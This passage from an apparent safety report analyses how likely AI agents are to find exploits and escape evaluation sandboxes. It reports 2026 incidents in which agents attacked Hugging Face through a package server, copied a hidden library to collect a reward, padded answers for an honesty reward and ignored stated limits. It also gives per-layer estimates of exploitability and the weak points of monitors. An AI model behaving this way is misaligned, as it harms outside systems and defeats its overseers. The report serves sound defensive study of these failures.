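1 − exp(−λT).

If a searcher finds exploits at a small rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding nothing in any one hour is about 1 − λ. Multiplying these chances over T hours gives exp(−λT), the chance of finding nothing in the whole search. At a rate of one exploit per 1,000 hours, the searcher has about a 10 percent chance of finding an exploit in 100 hours, a 63 percent chance in 1,000 hours, and a 95 percent chance in 3,000 hours.

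The formula is only as accurate as its value of λ, which depends on the searcher, the method and how much earlier searches have found. One of the NHL 26 searches found its first ten strategies at about 0.7 per hour. In the last 11 rounds of the longer search, the rate of useful new strategies fell to roughly 0.2 per hour, assuming all its rounds took equally long. λ can also rise suddenly, as it did for The Lost Levels after experts saw the clip of the crash.

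Uncertainty about λ also makes success less likely than the formula gives for the average λ. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a method can't find the exploit at all, and that otherwise λT = 6. The average λT is 3, for which the formula gives a 95 percent chance of success, but the true chance is just under 50 percent, and more hours of searching can't raise it above 50 percent.

Blind search is usually such a method. The Super Mario World run by Doomsday31415 and colleagues lasts 2,505 frames. A standard controller for that console has 12 buttons, each of which is either up or down on every frame. Even with only one controller, the number of possible input sequences is

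2^(12 × 2,505) = 2^30,060,

which has 9,049 digits. No computer could try more than a negligible fraction of them.

The exploit may still be easy to find, because many different sequences may lead to it. Random button presses in Celeste soon reproduced the jump through the spikes. How hard an exploit is to find depends on the share of sequences that work. If a trick needs all 12 buttons to be right on five particular frames and no other input matters, one sequence in 2^60 works, or about one in a billion billion.

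Feedback can greatly reduce the number of tries a search needs. There are 4,096 ways to press 12 buttons on one frame. If the searcher could check each frame's choice and return to a saved state when it was wrong, five frames would take at most 20,480 tries, and all 2,505 frames at most about 10.3 million. The players recorded only 23,139 retries because they knew the game well and could inspect its memory, although they also built on a decade of earlier work. A real search rarely gets such clear feedback on every frame, but even occasional signs of progress can make an otherwise impossible search manageable. Klissarov and colleagues gave their NetHack agent such signs by rewarding it for promising messages.

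### What a clean record can establish

Evaluators have often run an agent many times without seeing a breach, and want to know how rare breaches must be. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule for the same problem. If a complication has not happened in n patients, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its rate is 3/n.

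This follows from the discovery formula. The chance of seeing nothing in n runs at a rate of p per run is about exp(−pn), which falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. A rate above about 3/n would therefore produce a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. Winkler, Smith and Fryback add in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the rule assumes independent trials.

AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of the sandbox in any of the 122 runs of its hacking exercise. But in 10 of those runs, or 8.2 percent, an agent took unsanctioned action on the internet. If the runs were independent, the rate of breakout attempts was probably below 3/122, or about 2.5 percent, and a 95 percent interval for the rate of unsanctioned internet action would extend from about 4 to 15 percent.

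The agents already had internet access, so they had little reason to break out. The limit of 2.5 percent is therefore weak evidence of what they would do in a closed sandbox.

The overall rate was 8.2 percent, but it also varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Sol took both of its unsanctioned actions in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). Claude Mythos 5 must have accounted for the other nine runs, out of its 43 (21 percent). The remaining five models had none in 44 runs, which puts their combined rate below about 7 percent. Mythos 5 had no sandbox escapes, but with only 43 runs, its escape rate could still be as high as about 7 percent.

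Even these limits are too low, because the runs were not independent. Later agents used what an earlier one had left behind, and AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained effort by one agent. If the 122 runs carry only as much information as 40 independent ones, the upper limit on the rate of escape attempts rises from 2.5 to 7.5 percent.

InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's review covered 141,006 runs from several hacking benchmarks, including Cybench and CyberGym. The six runs with breaches come to one in 23,501, a rate nearly 2,000 times lower than AISI's. The two rates aren't a direct comparison of how well the agents behaved, because every agent in AISI's exercise had internet access, while most of the runs Anthropic reviewed presumably gave the agent no open path to a real company's systems.

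Showing that breaches are rare takes many runs. It takes about 3,000 independent runs without a breach to show that the breach rate is below one in 1,000, and about 3 million to show that it is below one in a million.

### Why long testing leaves faults behind

Evaluators can also look for the faults and repair them before an agent finds them. An example in security researcher Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) suggests that this is much harder than it sounds. Anderson imagines a large program with 1,000,000 bugs, each of which takes a tester an average of 1,000,000,000 hours to find. An attacker tests the program for 1,000 hours a year, while a defender tests it for 10,000,000.

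The attacker should find 1,000,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1 bug in a year, on average. Anderson writes that the defender finds 100,000 bugs and has a 10 percent chance of having found the attacker's, but both figures are ten times too high. The defender should find 10,000 bugs, or 1 percent of the total, and so has a 1 percent chance of having found the attacker's. Anderson gives the correct figures in *System Evaluation and Assurance* (2008), a chapter of a later textbook.

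The later version still contains one imprecise claim. It assumes 50,000 extra graduates raise the defender's testing to 100,000,000 hours a year, and concludes that the defender will have found the attacker's bug after ten years. By then the defender has done 1,000,000,000 hours of testing, the average time needed to find a given bug, so the chance of having found it is only 1 − exp(−1), or 63 percent. The attacker should have found about ten bugs in those ten years, and the chance that the defender knows all ten is 0.63^10, or about 1 percent.

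The attacker wins despite doing 100,000 times less work each year, because any one bug is enough for an attack and the defender has to find that particular bug to prevent it. Anderson notes that perhaps only 1 percent of the bugs matter for security. The attacker would then need 100 times as much effort, which is still far less than the defender's. The example depends on the program having very many independent bugs. It no longer holds if one repair removes a large group of them, or if the critical part of the program is small enough for the defender to find every bug in it.

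A related result explains why the bugs never seem to run out. The chance that a single bug survives T hours of random testing falls exponentially, as exp(−λT), so a bug that takes 1,000 hours to find on average is almost certainly gone after 10,000. But in large programs, the overall failure rate falls only about as fast as 1/T. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, show how the exponential decline for single bugs leads to this slower overall decline.

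Suppose a program has ten bugs that each appear about once in 100 hours, ten that appear once in 1,000 hours, ten that appear once in 10,000 hours, and so on. Testers fix every bug they find. After 1,000 hours of testing, nearly all the common bugs are gone, and the very rare ones hardly ever appear. Most of the remaining failures come from bugs that appear about once in 1,000 hours, and the program fails about once every 210 hours. After 10,000 hours, bugs ten times rarer cause most of the failures, and the program fails about once every 2,100 hours, so ten times as much testing has made it only ten times as reliable.

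In symbols, if the number of bugs with rates near ε is proportional to 1/ε, the total failure rate after T hours is

∫ ε × (k/ε) × exp(−εT) dε = k/T,

where k is a constant that depends on the program and on how widely the testers look. According to Brady and colleagues, data on the bugs in commercial software fit this distribution well, and under reasonable assumptions no program can improve faster. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* also found a slow decline in data on two operating systems, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1.

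In the example above, each tenfold increase in total testing uncovers about ten more bugs. This may be why players were still finding new warps in Ocarina of Time after 25 years, although nobody has measured their effort well enough to check.

The result assumes that testers keep testing in the same way. Brady and colleagues observe that when a program passes to a new tester, that person often finds several important bugs quickly, because people with different habits reach different parts of the program. HappyLee (2026), in *Super Mario Bros. 2 "game end glitch" in 07:44.668*, describes trying code execution in The Lost Levels for the first time and finding a way to save nine frames. This was a better route, not a new fault, but it illustrates how a newcomer can help. A capable agent is also a new tester, so an environment that has worked as intended with people or weaker agents may not do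 so with a capable one.

### Estimates by layer

The table gives rough chances that an agent would find an exploit in a rich environment that nobody has deliberately attacked before. The hypothetical agent is about as good at hacking as the best models of late 2026, and it searches for a few weeks with access to the code and instructions to look for one. These figures are judgments based on the cases, and another person could reasonably choose different ones.

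| Layer | An exploit exists | The agent finds one, if it exists | Both | Confidence in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game logic and engine | Over 95% | 80–95% | 75–95% | Fairly high |
| Memory | 60–95% | 40–80% | 25–75% | Low |
| Harness | 40–90% | 60–90% | 25–80% | Moderate |
| Sandbox | 50–90% | 10–50% | 5–45% | Low |

The evidence on game logic and the engine comes from players, trained agents and even random button presses. Many of these searchers had much less ability or time than the imagined agent. The main reason for doubt is that people rarely report failed searches.

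The memory estimate is wide because it depends heavily on the program. Older games and programs that handle memory directly are near the top of the range, and programs in languages that check every use of memory are near the bottom or below it. Access to the code seems to help a lot, since an OpenAI model found the NetHack crash within hours. An agent with only a controller would probably do much worse, judging by how long specialists worked on Super Mario Bros.

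The best evidence on how many harnesses have exploits is Anthropic's review of its training environments, which flagged more than 10 percent of them. The share with exploits a determined agent could find is probably higher, because the review did not deliberately attack each environment. Dharna and colleagues report that 16 of their 26 anecdotes had never been documented before. Not all of these involve exploits, but the number suggests that many odd results go unpublished. Faults in a harness are often easy to find, as they were for the StarCraft II agents.

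The sandbox estimate covers both software flaws and mistakes such as an internet connection left open by accident. The incidents of summer 2026 included both. But these are the cases that became public, and AISI has described a model that tried to reach its evaluation systems and failed. AISI also built SandboxEscapeBench to test whether agents can break out of a container (a common kind of sandbox) inside a hardened virtual machine. The estimate for a small, simple sandbox could be well below the range in the table.

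All these figures are for an agent that has been told to look for exploits. Whether it would use one without that instruction depends more on its training and circumstances than on the layer, as the wide range of cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests suggests. The frequency of breaches that reach real systems varies even more, from one in 23,501 runs in Anthropic's review to more than half of the OpenAI agents that shared a channel. In everyday work with normal safeguards, the chance that a current agent breaks out of a sandbox on its own initiative is probably far below 1 percent per run, but we can't tell from the evidence whether it is one in 1,000 or one in a million.

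## What the record implies for sandboxed evaluation

An agent that breaks the intended rules of a test can get a score without using the skill the evaluators wanted to measure. It can also affect people and systems outside the test. Someone who sees only the test results can easily miss both problems.

AISI describes the first failure as a model appearing to complete a difficult task when it has actually exploited the task or its environment. The score is then too high. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, published in December 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives an example from a test meant to have agents attack a server through a particular known flaw. The instructions did not require agents to use that flaw, so an agent could pass by crashing the server with a cruder attack. CAISI had also been running a well-known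 programming benchmark with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It discovered this only by reading transcripts the others had posted, because the difference was not apparent from the scores.

An agent may affect real systems without changing its score, so a low score doesn't rule out such effects. In a capture-the-flag test, for example, the flag is on a simulated machine, so an agent that breaks into a real company instead will usually get the same score as any other agent that failed.

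Preventing agents from cheating a scorer can make their attacks on outside systems worse. Greenblatt found that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to get past a scorer they wrongly believed was strict. A scorer that really was strict would have produced more trustworthy results but would not have protected Hugging Face.

### Lessons from particular cases

An evaluator that knows of no incidents in its tests may have missed some. Anthropic's July review of 141,006 runs missed some transcripts in which the model also had internet access. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) reports that it found these in August, along with a fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. This result is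 much better evidence than a clean record that no one has checked.

A small sample of transcripts would probably have missed the incidents. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the company's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Someone who read 1,000 of these transcripts at random would have had less than a 10 percent chance of finding an incident.

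Fixing an exploit doesn't remove an agent's reason to look for another. By early July, OpenAI's agents had taken over an internal server that supplied them with software packages and used it to reach the internet. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. According to OpenAI, agents reached the internet again early the next day through a different flaw in the same software.

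Sometimes isolating an agent gave it a reason to try to get out. In May, an agent that OpenAI was training had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI hadn't intended. The agent tried to get online through the package server and failed. Evaluators who seal an environment therefore need to check that agents can still complete its tasks.

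When scores rise, someone has to look at what the agents are doing. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and earned a reward, which made similar behavior more likely. In the scores, this would have looked like progress in programming. Anthropic caught a similar problem in February, when a model in training began writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. The model was also adding more and more disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty, and Anthropic discarded three days of training.

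CAISI uses AI reviewers to pick out suspicious transcripts because there are too many for people to read. These reviewers raised many false alarms until CAISI gave them a description of how each task was supposed to be solved. Evaluators who want to detect breaches therefore have a practical reason to write down their intended rules, which game designers rarely do. People still have to judge the results, and they make mistakes too. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

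An agent can reach real systems even when it has been told that it is isolated. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, which gave them a reason to treat any real system they found as part of the simulation. The prototype that eventually stopped its attack first spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was in a replica of the entire internet. When Anthropic reran the prototype from points in the transcript, it usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped by luck.

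The reruns also changed Anthropic's view of the incidents. In July, it had accepted the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased toward that conclusion, and regrets making strong claims based only on what they said. Claude Mythos 5 barely changed its behavior when Anthropic made it clearer that the internet was real, until the evidence was unambiguous. But Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

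Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the environment. This wording is better, but agents can still disobey it. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI's agents knew which simulated networks they were allowed to attack, and some went further anyway.

Finally, isolation must not depend on the environment's code being free of faults, since a rich environment will almost certainly have some. It also should not depend on a single barrier outside that code. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. OpenAI's network controls still kept it off the internet until it got around them through the package server.

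Adding barriers to a sandbox helps much less when they share a weak point. If an agent must get past three independent barriers and has a 10 percent chance of defeating each, it gets out one time in 1,000. If all three rely on the same server and the agent has a 10 percent chance of defeating that server, it gets out one time in ten.

AISI concludes that containment should not depend on a model choosing to leave its boundaries alone. Anthropic's tests of newer models support this. In a simulated hacking task with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30 percent of the time in such tests, which is a large improvement but still far too often to do without a sandbox.

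### Realism and containment

Evaluators could avoid many of these problems by testing agents in small, sealed environments, but they would learn less. Irregular argues that real attackers use the internet, so a hacking test without it is less realistic and may miss risks that appear after a model's release. Strict rules can also distort results. CAISI once forbade agents to look up "any additional information" about the flaw they were attacking, but later decided to let them download the program's source code, as human researchers often do.

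But each realistic detail can also introduce a problem. The most serious of Anthropic's incidents began with a fictional company whose name matched a real website. Irregular says it usually checks such names, but its initial review missed this site. Even a thorough check can go out of date, because people keep registering new domains. Realism also makes it harder for an agent to notice when it has left the simulation.

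Evaluators can compromise by allowing only the access that the tasks need. CAISI found that its agents mostly used the internet to install software packages. It therefore decided to run coding tests offline, and to let agents in hacking tests install packages and visit a short list of approved sites. This is sensible, but OpenAI's agents got out through a package server that was a similar compromise. Evaluators still have to secure a narrow connection, though this is easier than securing open internet access.

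The right balance also changes as agents improve. AISI judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

Evaluators often have little time for such checks. Irregular typically has two or three days to run thousands of simulations. Chris Canal, who runs another testing company, says in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* that independent evaluators used to get about five weeks with a model before its release and now sometimes get five days.

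### Detecting glitches automatically

Since designers can't anticipate every exploit, software that detects exploits as they occur would help. *Speedrun ruiner research idea*, an informal proposal posted online, suggests building a tool that monitors any game's memory and blocks glitches, which would ruin the game for speedrunners. The author argues that a tool that could stop speedrunners would probably also work well in the environments where AI agents are trained, at least until the agents became superintelligent.

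Under the proposal's scoring rule, the tool gains 10 points for each glitch it blocks, multiplied by the glitch's importance, and loses 5 points for each clever but legitimate move it blocks, multiplied by the move's benefit to the player. It also loses points if it slows the game down or needs many hours of glitch-free human play to learn from. The author, who had thought of the idea 20 minutes earlier, gave a 25 percent chance that someone could build a general tool and a 50 percent chance that the methods would transfer well to AI training. If the second figure assumes that the tool exists, the chance of both is 12.5 percent.

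In the comments, the author suggests finding where a game stores values such as the player's position, score and inventory, then watching for sudden changes. This might catch Ganondoor, which takes Link from the first dungeon to the end of Ocarina of Time in one step. But the game's legitimate warps also cause sudden changes, and many breaches cause none. Players who climbed to the Ice Beam early in Metroid Prime went up the wall by ordinary movement, and the hide-and-seek seekers slid across the floor on their boxes. Catching these would require a description of what the designers meant to prevent.

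A tool that instead looks for unusual behavior may block excellent play. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2016 match in which the Go program AlphaGo played a move so strange that some players thought its human operator had made a mistake. The move was legal and turned out to be brilliant, but a detector trained on human games might well have flagged it. The proposal's scoring rule penalizes blocking such a move half as much as it rewards blocking an equally important glitch. That penalty seems too small if researchers want agents to make discoveries.

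One commenter objected that the glitch detector either won't work or isn't needed, because any human feedback that could teach it to recognize glitches could also train the agent itself. The author accepted that this might be right, but defended the detector as one more low-effort safeguard. The objection seems too strong, because recognizing a glitch after it has happened may be easier than training an agent never to use one.

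Another commenter thought a detector for one particular game would be much more feasible than a general one. CAISI's experience supports this, since its AI reviewers became more reliable when given the intended solution to each task. But if agents lose reward whenever such a detector catches them during training, they may learn to avoid detection instead of learning to avoid exploits. Anthropic says it modified the detector it uses in training to avoid encouraging this.

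### The strength of modern isolation

The strongest reason to doubt that evaluators can learn much from old games is that modern systems isolate programs far better than any 1990s console did. The Super Nintendo did nothing to stop its processor from running data as code. A modern operating system uses the processor's memory protection to keep programs out of each other's memory. A virtual machine, software that imitates a whole computer, adds another barrier, much as an emulator does between a game and the computer it runs on.

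Some software offers even stronger guarantees. One example is seL4, a small kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls memory and which programs can communicate. Its developers have a computer-checked mathematical proof that its roughly 10,000 lines of code meet their specification. Further proofs show that a correctly configured system stops programs from reading or changing data without permission. If the proofs' assumptions hold, an agent won't find the kinds of fault they rule out, however long it searches.

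However, the proofs assume that the hardware works correctly, as does some code they don't cover, such as the code that starts the machine. They don't rule out every leak through timing, in which one program learns about another from how long operations take. They also don't cover the programs that run on the kernel, so NetHack's faulty Oracle check would be just as easy to exploit on seL4. And even a perfect kernel will allow a sandbox to use the internet if an evaluator mistakenly gives it permission.

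Mistakes of that kind caused several of the 2026 breaches, including all four of Anthropic's and one from a test run by Irregular that OpenAI disclosed in August. A stronger kernel would not have prevented any of these. But they are weak evidence of how common such mistakes are, because they all involved the same contractor, Irregular. Irregular even traces its customers' disclosures to a single test scenario, although Anthropic says its incidents involved different scenarios.

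Anthropic's review of its own recent tests found the same pattern. In tests run inside its sandbox software, the review found no case of a model breaking through to outside resources. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems.

In the Hugging Face breach, a verified kernel might have stopped the agents from taking over the virtual machine, but its proof would not have covered the package server. Super Mario World therefore doesn't prove that a capable agent can break every sandbox, but a test can still be insecure when its sandbox runs on excellent software.

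### Changes announced after the breaches

The organizations involved have announced changes to both their sandboxes and their tests.

| Organization | Isolation | Tasks and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Finer network controls; staff must justify any internet access | More checks that the intended solution works |
| Anthropic | Stronger sandboxes for high-risk hacking tests; no internet by default | Explicit limits in every prompt; outside testers confirm that tasks are solvable |
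| OpenAI | Virtual machines for high-risk code; two independent layers of network controls | Training that rewards agents for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible |
| Irregular | More layers of defense; a team to challenge its security assumptions | Clearer agreements with customers about each test; repeated checks of fictional names |

AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI also said they would monitor more tests while they are running. OpenAI is clarifying who can stop a test, which might have helped in June. Staff had traced suspicious network activity to a hacking test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

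These changes slow research and require more computing. OpenAI said in its first statement that it was adopting strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new security measures add an average of 20 percent to the computing needed for parts of training. OpenAI told reporters that the measures were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

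We can't yet tell from these announcements how well the changes work. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company improved that monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so this is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different kind of breach.
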